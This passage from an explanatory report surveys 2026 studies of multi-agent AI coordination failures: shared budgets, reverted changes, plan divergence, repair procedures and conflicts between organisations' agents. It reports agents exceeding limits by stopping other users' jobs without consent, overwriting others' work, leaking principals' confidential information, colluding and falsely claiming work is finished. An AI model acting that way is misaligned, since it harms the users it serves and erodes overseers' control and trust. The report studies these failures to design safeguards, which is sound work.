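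These checks prevent agents from acting on old information, but they don't make agents interpret an instruction the same way. If an agent reads the current specification and takes "archive" to mean "delete", every version number will match and the checks will pass. The archiving tool has to block deletions, using the definition the manager approved.

### Limits that belong to the whole team

Each agent can stay within its own limits while the team exceeds a shared limit. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each sees that nobody has spent anything, each can reasonably spend 6, for a total of 12.

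Heng tested this with a planner, an executor and a verifier that together could run at most 20 commands. Each arrangement had five runs:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Teams ran 57–72 commands |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | The median fell from 70 to 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Every run stopped at exactly 20 |
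| Fixed shares of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | Neither role could use the other's share |

Showing agents the count helped, but most teams still went over the limit. The harness refused as many as 32 further attempts in a single run. Enforcing the limit didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task. Giving each agent a fixed share is simpler because nobody has to track the total, but one agent may use up its share while another has some left.

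An earlier version of the experiment failed because parts of the test defined the budget differently, so the limit enforced by the harness made no difference. The software counted entries in an internal record, the tasks set limits between 15 and 30, and the grader allowed 20 commands. A company that limits its agents to "500 emails" should decide whether that means messages sent or customers contacted before writing code to enforce it.

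### Changes that something later undoes

A change can pass every check and then disappear. Heng tested this in a simulation of a phone company's customer service. In three tasks, an agent correctly changed a customer's settings, and the simulation then silently reversed the change. The average scores over 15 episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

- 0.00 for an agent with no extra checks
- 0.07 when software checked each action against company policy as the agent took it
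- 1.00 when the harness kept watching the completed change and sent the agent one notice if it disappeared.

Most agents that didn't get the notice believed they had finished. Agents that got it redid the change in all 15 episodes. Heng acknowledges that an ordinary program that regularly compared the settings with their intended values should do equally well.

In two other tasks, a figure changed after the agent had read it. With only the policy checks, the agent used the old figure in all ten episodes, and the benchmark's grading didn't penalise the error. Version checks prevented it every time.

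Heng works for Tote AI and designed both the harness and the experiments. The samples are small, all these runs used one model, and Heng caused the reversals deliberately, so the scores don't show how often changes disappear in practice. The budget result still seems fairly convincing, because a limit that software enforces can't depend much on the model. The accounts team could apply the same idea by checking, a day after archiving the accounts, that they are still in the archive, in case another agent has restored them.

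### Detecting divergence during a run

All these checks apply when an agent makes a change or after it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, tested a way to find disagreements earlier. A manager agent divides the task into steps, records which steps must come before others, and assigns them to agents. During the run, it compares three things:

- each agent's stated goal with the goal it was given, using both the similarity of the wording and a model's judgement
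- each agent's plan with its assigned plan
- the facts that different agents report.

If a goal or plan differs by more than a set amount, or if well-supported facts conflict, the manager resolves the difference and sends a correction to the agents it affects. The difference between two plans is

$$D = \frac{\text{actions that differ} + \text{order rules that differ}}{\text{all actions} + \text{all order rules}}$$

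Suppose the assigned plan is to list accounts, email their owners and then archive the accounts. This plan has three actions and two order rules. An agent that plans to delete the accounts instead of archiving them differs in one of five parts, or 20%. In a plan with 20 actions and 19 order rules, the same substitution would be a difference of less than 3%. A single limit could therefore miss a disastrous step in a long plan, so any unplanned deletion should raise an alarm whatever the score.

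A team that already had a shared record and a memory of past procedures scored 45.3% on office tasks, and adding these comparisons raised its score to 54.7%. The gains were smaller on web tasks (34.0% to 38.3%) and simulated household tasks (86.6% to 89.6%). These scores measure how much work the team completed, not how many disagreements the manager caught or how often it raised a false alarm. The method also treats the manager's plan as correct, so a manager that has misread the instruction may wrongly correct an agent that read it properly.

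Agents' plans can also fail in combination even when each agent follows its own. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) estimates before agents act whether their combined plans will meet a task's requirements, such as having enough agents in the right place with the right tools. If not, software starts a discussion between the agents involved and identifies the requirement they are likely to miss. In one run of a game, three agents kept collecting wood when they already had enough to make tools. After the discussion, they started making tools, and later collected stone and coal. Yang and colleagues report that the method improved success in two simulated environments but required more messages and time. However, both environments have exact rules, whereas a company would first have to write down its requirements.

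In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put misaligned agents into four-player teams for 720 episodes of a cooking game. How well teams coped depended less on detection alone than on whether a single message named both the misaligned agent and the problem. In the accounts case, "Agent C is deleting accounts that should be archived under version 3" would help the other agents respond better than "Something looks wrong with the accounts".

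### Repairing a conflict

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete repair procedure, but the evidence on its parts supports this order:

1. Stop every agent that can change the affected records, and save their current state.
2. Establish which reading the manager intended.
3. Correct the specification, give it a new version number and send it to every agent.
4. Undo the work that relied on the wrong reading, and redo only that work.
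5. If no agent has the authority to choose between the readings, refer the choice to a human before changing anything else.

The current state should be saved before any repair because a hasty recovery can destroy good work, as it did for the Cursor user whose shared folder an agent reset. The agents may repeat the mistake if they redo the work before the intended reading is established. A majority vote can't settle that reading because the agents may share a wrong one. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, a report of the differences helped far less than the full specification. The corrected version should also go to agents that weren't involved in the conflict, because they may hold the wrong reading but not have acted on it yet.

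Redoing only the affected work can save a lot of time. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. Uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13% of trials. Locking shared records gave accurate results but was only 4% faster than running the agents in sequence. Restarting an agent after a conflict was slower than running them in sequence and used 83% more tokens.

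The CoAgent system tells an agent what has changed and lets it decide which of its steps to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns and used about 15% more tokens. In the example with the trial copy, the agent read the new version and changed one setting, which took about 6 seconds, compared with about 29 for starting again. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent misjudged whether a change affected its work.

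Before CoAgent carries out an action, it saves what it would need to undo that action, such as a copy of a database that an agent is about to delete. Nobody can reverse an email or a payment, so CoAgent holds these back until the agents earlier in the agreed order have finished. The emails to inactive customers should likewise wait until the company has checked the combined list.

Finding the smallest repair can be much harder than finding the conflict. Heng proves this for networks in which each link states that two items are the same or opposite. Software can find a contradiction in time proportional to the size of the network, but no known method can quickly find the smallest set of links to change in every large network. A company can accept a repair that is slightly larger than necessary, as long as one agent or person chooses it. If every agent involved makes its own correction, together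 they may remove far more than necessary, as the agents in Heng's vocabulary experiment did.

Sometimes the specification is clear about what each agent should do, but the orders conflict, as when the legal department wants accounts deleted and the finance department wants them kept. The agents can't reliably resolve such a conflict by discussing it. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, a communication channel recovered only a small part of the performance that coding agents lost when they worked separately for different people, even though one solution could have satisfied both requests. The agents should leave the accounts as they are and send a human the two orders, the records affected and the consequences of each choice.

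## Agents that answer to different people or organisations

In the accounts example so far, a manager could say what "inactive" means. Suppose the company also sends its payments provider a monthly file listing every account's status. The company's agent marks an account "inactive" after 365 days without a login or payment, though the company hopes some of these customers will return. The provider uses "inactive" for customers whose contracts have ended, so its agent deletes their saved card details. The file passes every format check, and both agents report success. When a customer returns, staff can restore the account but can't charge the card.

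Two organisations can share a schema, fill in its fields correctly and still interpret them differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of such fields.

Most remedies within one company depend on someone who can read and correct every agent's instructions, and nobody can do that when the agents belong to different firms. The provider may not want to show its specification, its definition of a term may suit hundreds of other clients, and neither firm's manager can overrule the other. Mistakes are also harder to repair. Reid and colleagues point out that once an action has crossed the boundary between two organisations, the one that started it can't reverse it alone and has to rely on cooperation, the contract or the law. They count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, so two departments of one company can have the same problem.

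### Differences of meaning and differences of interest

Agents can also clash because their principals want different things. If the provider pays to store card details, it may want to delete as many as it can, whatever the company meant by "inactive". Reid and colleagues use the term *mixed-motive dynamics* for cases where agents share some goals and disagree on others. They treat this as a separate risk factor from semantic divergence.

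One way to tell the two apart is to explain to each side what the other means and see whether either would change what it does. If the provider would keep the cards once it knew, a definition solves the problem. If it would still delete them, the firms need a price, a limit or a rule, and some way to enforce it.

The two kinds of difference can also occur together. A firm that profits from an ambiguous word has little reason to clear it up, and a hostile agent could exploit the ambiguity.

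### Two developers and one codebase

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* introduces ParallACT, a 2026 benchmark of 155 tasks. In each task, two developers independently ask their own coding agents to change the same software, and neither request mentions the other.

In the 70 *complementary* tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the 85 *contradictory* tasks, both agents have to change the same code, and simply combining their changes fails. In one example, one developer wants to select fields and the other wants compact output, and both changes would use the same argument position in a function. Every task, even a contradictory one, has a solution that satisfies both developers (in this example, two separate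 arguments), so ParallACT doesn't test what agents do when their principals want incompatible results.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to one agent that has both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
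| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Aware of each other, no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Free messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Checkpoints, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Checkpoints, separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each agent sees both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
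| Two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

A single agent with both requests and all the tests solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, so the unaware agents' main problem wasn't a lack of skill. Pairs still solved only 38% when each agent could run the tests for its own request.

Knowing that another agent existed made no significant difference. Checkpoints, at which agents announced each planned change and settled it before continuing, worked best with separate inboxes. They doubled success on contradictory tasks but also nearly doubled the cost. If $c$ is an arrangement's cost and $s$ its success rate on these tasks, the tokens it uses per solved task, relative to the single agent, are

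$$\frac{c/s}{1/0.62}$$

This comes to about 4.5 for unaware pairs and 4.3 for pairs with inboxes, so the messages barely reduced it. It is about 1.4 for agents that took one turn each.

A model that resolves merge conflicts didn't help much either. The success rates above count a pair as successful if any of three ways of combining its changes worked, one of which used this model. Without the model, unaware Opus pairs solved 14% of contradictory tasks instead of 16%, and pairs with inboxes solved 22% instead of 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

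The researchers also ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on all 155 tasks. On average, replacing one informed agent with two unaware ones cut success from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. When the two agents took turns, success rose back to 60% and 71%, respectively.

Taking turns is impractical for large groups, since with a hundred developers the last agent would have to wait for 99 others. Agents can also overwrite each other's work, which matters when they have different principals. They did this in 30% of handoffs when they could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they couldn't. The transcripts suggest that they compared those edits with their own request and mistook them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes accepted the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. Recording why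 each change was made and for whom, as well as what changed, would probably help.

Most failures in ParallACT seem to happen because the agents lack information. Agents that saw both requests did nearly as well as the single agent. In 53% of the complementary failures, the changes merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's signature or the shape of the data, which an agreed interface would fix. The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit.

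Agents that saw both requests also tended to decide who would own the contested code. Runs in which they chose an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for other runs, but choosing an owner may be easier on easier tasks. Two firms might be unwilling to share their requests. The researchers chose tasks that require coordination, so these rates don't measure how often independent requests conflict in practice.

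### Sharing a budget, a clinic and a group order

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving users whose requests compete for something limited: one agent for all users, called the coordinator, and a team in which each user had their own agent. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and the teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

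In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. Opus 5 teams scored 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams scored 12% with messages and 2% without, compared with 32% for the coordinator.

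Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group score can hide that some users lost work without their consent.

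The agents' interests differ, so a shared definition of "budget" wouldn't help. They already know the limit and still need someone to decide whose jobs matter most. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own raised scores for every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. Paliskara and colleagues considered this consistent with nobody having taken responsibility for priorities. When they told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator. That comparison somewhat favours the leader, because every leader was told to spend the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

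Agents may not need a leader if they have an agreed priority order. In the second setting, four users want to merge code changes before a release deadline, and there isn't enough time to test them all. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 81% and 78% of the best possible value, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. Teams reached 97% with a leader, a priority order and an early decision to drop the least important change. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well with just the priority order, and Sonnet 5 agents did too once they were also told to drop the least important change.

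Group orders failed instead because agents often went ahead before a waiting message reached them. In these tasks, users share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request was in that agent's context at the time in only 47–67%.

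The researchers then reran Claude teams' failed runs with different remedies:

| Change | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The leader probably made no difference because a leader that hasn't read the request can't honour it any better than another agent can. Late information was more of a problem in these runs than conflicting interests, and forcing the agent to read its messages addressed the delay directly.

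The remaining setting is a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient by a deadline, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another time. The facts that show a case is urgent arrive either in one call or scattered over several. These are the shares of cases in which both patients got suitable appointments:

| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
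|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When the facts arrived in one call, the gap between coordinator and team was small for three of the five models. Most teams did much worse when the facts were scattered, but missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact and still didn't book the patient in time.

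The clinic comes closest to a difference of meaning, because the agents applied their own standards for what counted as helping an urgent patient. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents had usually offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or the emergency department. The researchers then told every agent that an urgent patient must have a same-day visit, and that it should act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, better than the coordinators had done without these rules. A clinic could reasonably set such rules for visiting agents because it controls the calendar, but two firms with equal standing would first have to agree on them.

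### Failures that cross a boundary

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, from October 2026, covers a wider range of work. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from cooperative legal work to contract negotiations between buyers and sellers. Each agent had private files, tools and instructions. The resulting taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories:

| Category | Modes | Example |
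|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent drafts a document without contacting the agent that holds the missing files. |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Two parties file records of the same matter that disagree. |
| Verification | 4 | An agent relies on another's claim without checking its source. |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | A buyer's agent tells the seller its principal's private spending policy. |

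Differences of meaning would mostly fall under grounding and consistency, a category that also includes cases where an agent submits a result before others have replied. Clearer definitions would do little to stop conduct failures such as collusion and false claims that work is finished.

In one legal task, an agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. An outsider can't distinguish such an error from a lie without logs of what each agent could see and did, and two firms may not be willing to show each other those logs.

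In the recorded runs, the researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. The agents that filed consistent records sometimes compared their exact wording before filing. That would catch two different prices or dates, but not a difference in what the two firms mean by "inactive", because both firms' records would contain the same word.

Matching records don't prove that the agents served their principals well either. After one service failure, the client's and the vendor's agents both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching records but missed terms that could have improved the joint result. The researchers relied largely on automated tagging and tested most models in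 only one harness, so they claim that these failures occur but make no claim about how common they are.

### Whose meaning should prevail

Reid and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, sorts multi-agent systems by how much authority the parties share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no rules in common. Where organisations do accept common rules, the framework assigns controls to each firm, to the agreement between the firms and to the infrastructure they share. These are the controls most relevant here:

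| Who acts | When meanings differ | When interests differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm | Have agents ask about unclear terms | Require a person's approval for irreversible or high-value deals |
| The agreement | Define key terms, test the agents together and say how to settle a disputed reading | Set standards of conduct and limits on use |
| Shared infrastructure | Enforce message formats and provide a place for joint tests | Enforce quotas or prices and keep records of past conduct |

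Reid and colleagues present these controls as an analysis and didn't test them. The experiments above support some of them indirectly.

A common standard makes most sense when many firms exchange the same kind of record. Each firm then translates its vocabulary once and doesn't need separate definitions for every partner. But Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently.

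Two firms that work together regularly can negotiate definitions for just the terms they exchange. The company and the provider could replace "inactive" in the monthly file with "dormant, keep card" and "contract ended, delete card". Neither would have to change the terms it uses internally, and both could test the new ones on sample accounts before using them. People should approve any definitions that agents draft, since agents in the contract negotiations sometimes revealed limits their principals wanted to keep private. New terms won't help much if the provider wants to delete the cards anyway.

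A neutral coordinator has the strongest experimental support, because a single agent with all the requests did much better than separate agents in both ParallACT and *Worse Together*. But the coordinator has to see everyone's requests, which competing firms may refuse to share. Reid and colleagues add that developers train models mainly to serve one user, so a model dealing with several parties may leak information between them. The coordinator also needs a rule for choosing between users, who may not accept its choices. The leader that ranked jobs strictly by value had explicit permission to give some users nothing. Such an arrangement seems more suitable for departments that share a budget than for rival firms.

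The contract can instead specify whose reading prevails. Reid and colleagues recommend a dispute clause that provides an authoritative reading, so that recovery doesn't stall while each firm insists its own agent was right. Such a clause is easy to add and can cover terms that nobody thought to define, but on its own it settles the dispute only after the provider has deleted the cards. It may also turn a difference of meaning into a conflict of interest, since a firm whose reading always prevails can gain by stretching it. Reid and colleagues list liability among the matters the agreement should settle, but they don't propose how to divide it and leave the application of existing law to legal scholars and regulators.

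For the company and its provider, I would negotiate the few terms that trigger irreversible actions and cover the rest with a clause that says which reading prevails. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents acknowledge the terms in a structured form before committing to a transaction, followed by a waiting period in which either principal can step in. The acknowledgement should state the consequence. "3,912 accounts marked inactive" would look right to both firms, but "I will permanently delete the saved cards of 3,912 customers" would alert the company to the problem.

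Agents that interact on the open internet may have no contract and nobody to enforce one. They can't reliably tell a misunderstanding from an attack, so Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown counterparty as untrusted. An agent should therefore not delete, pay or disclose anything based on a status flag unless its own principal has confirmed what the flag means.
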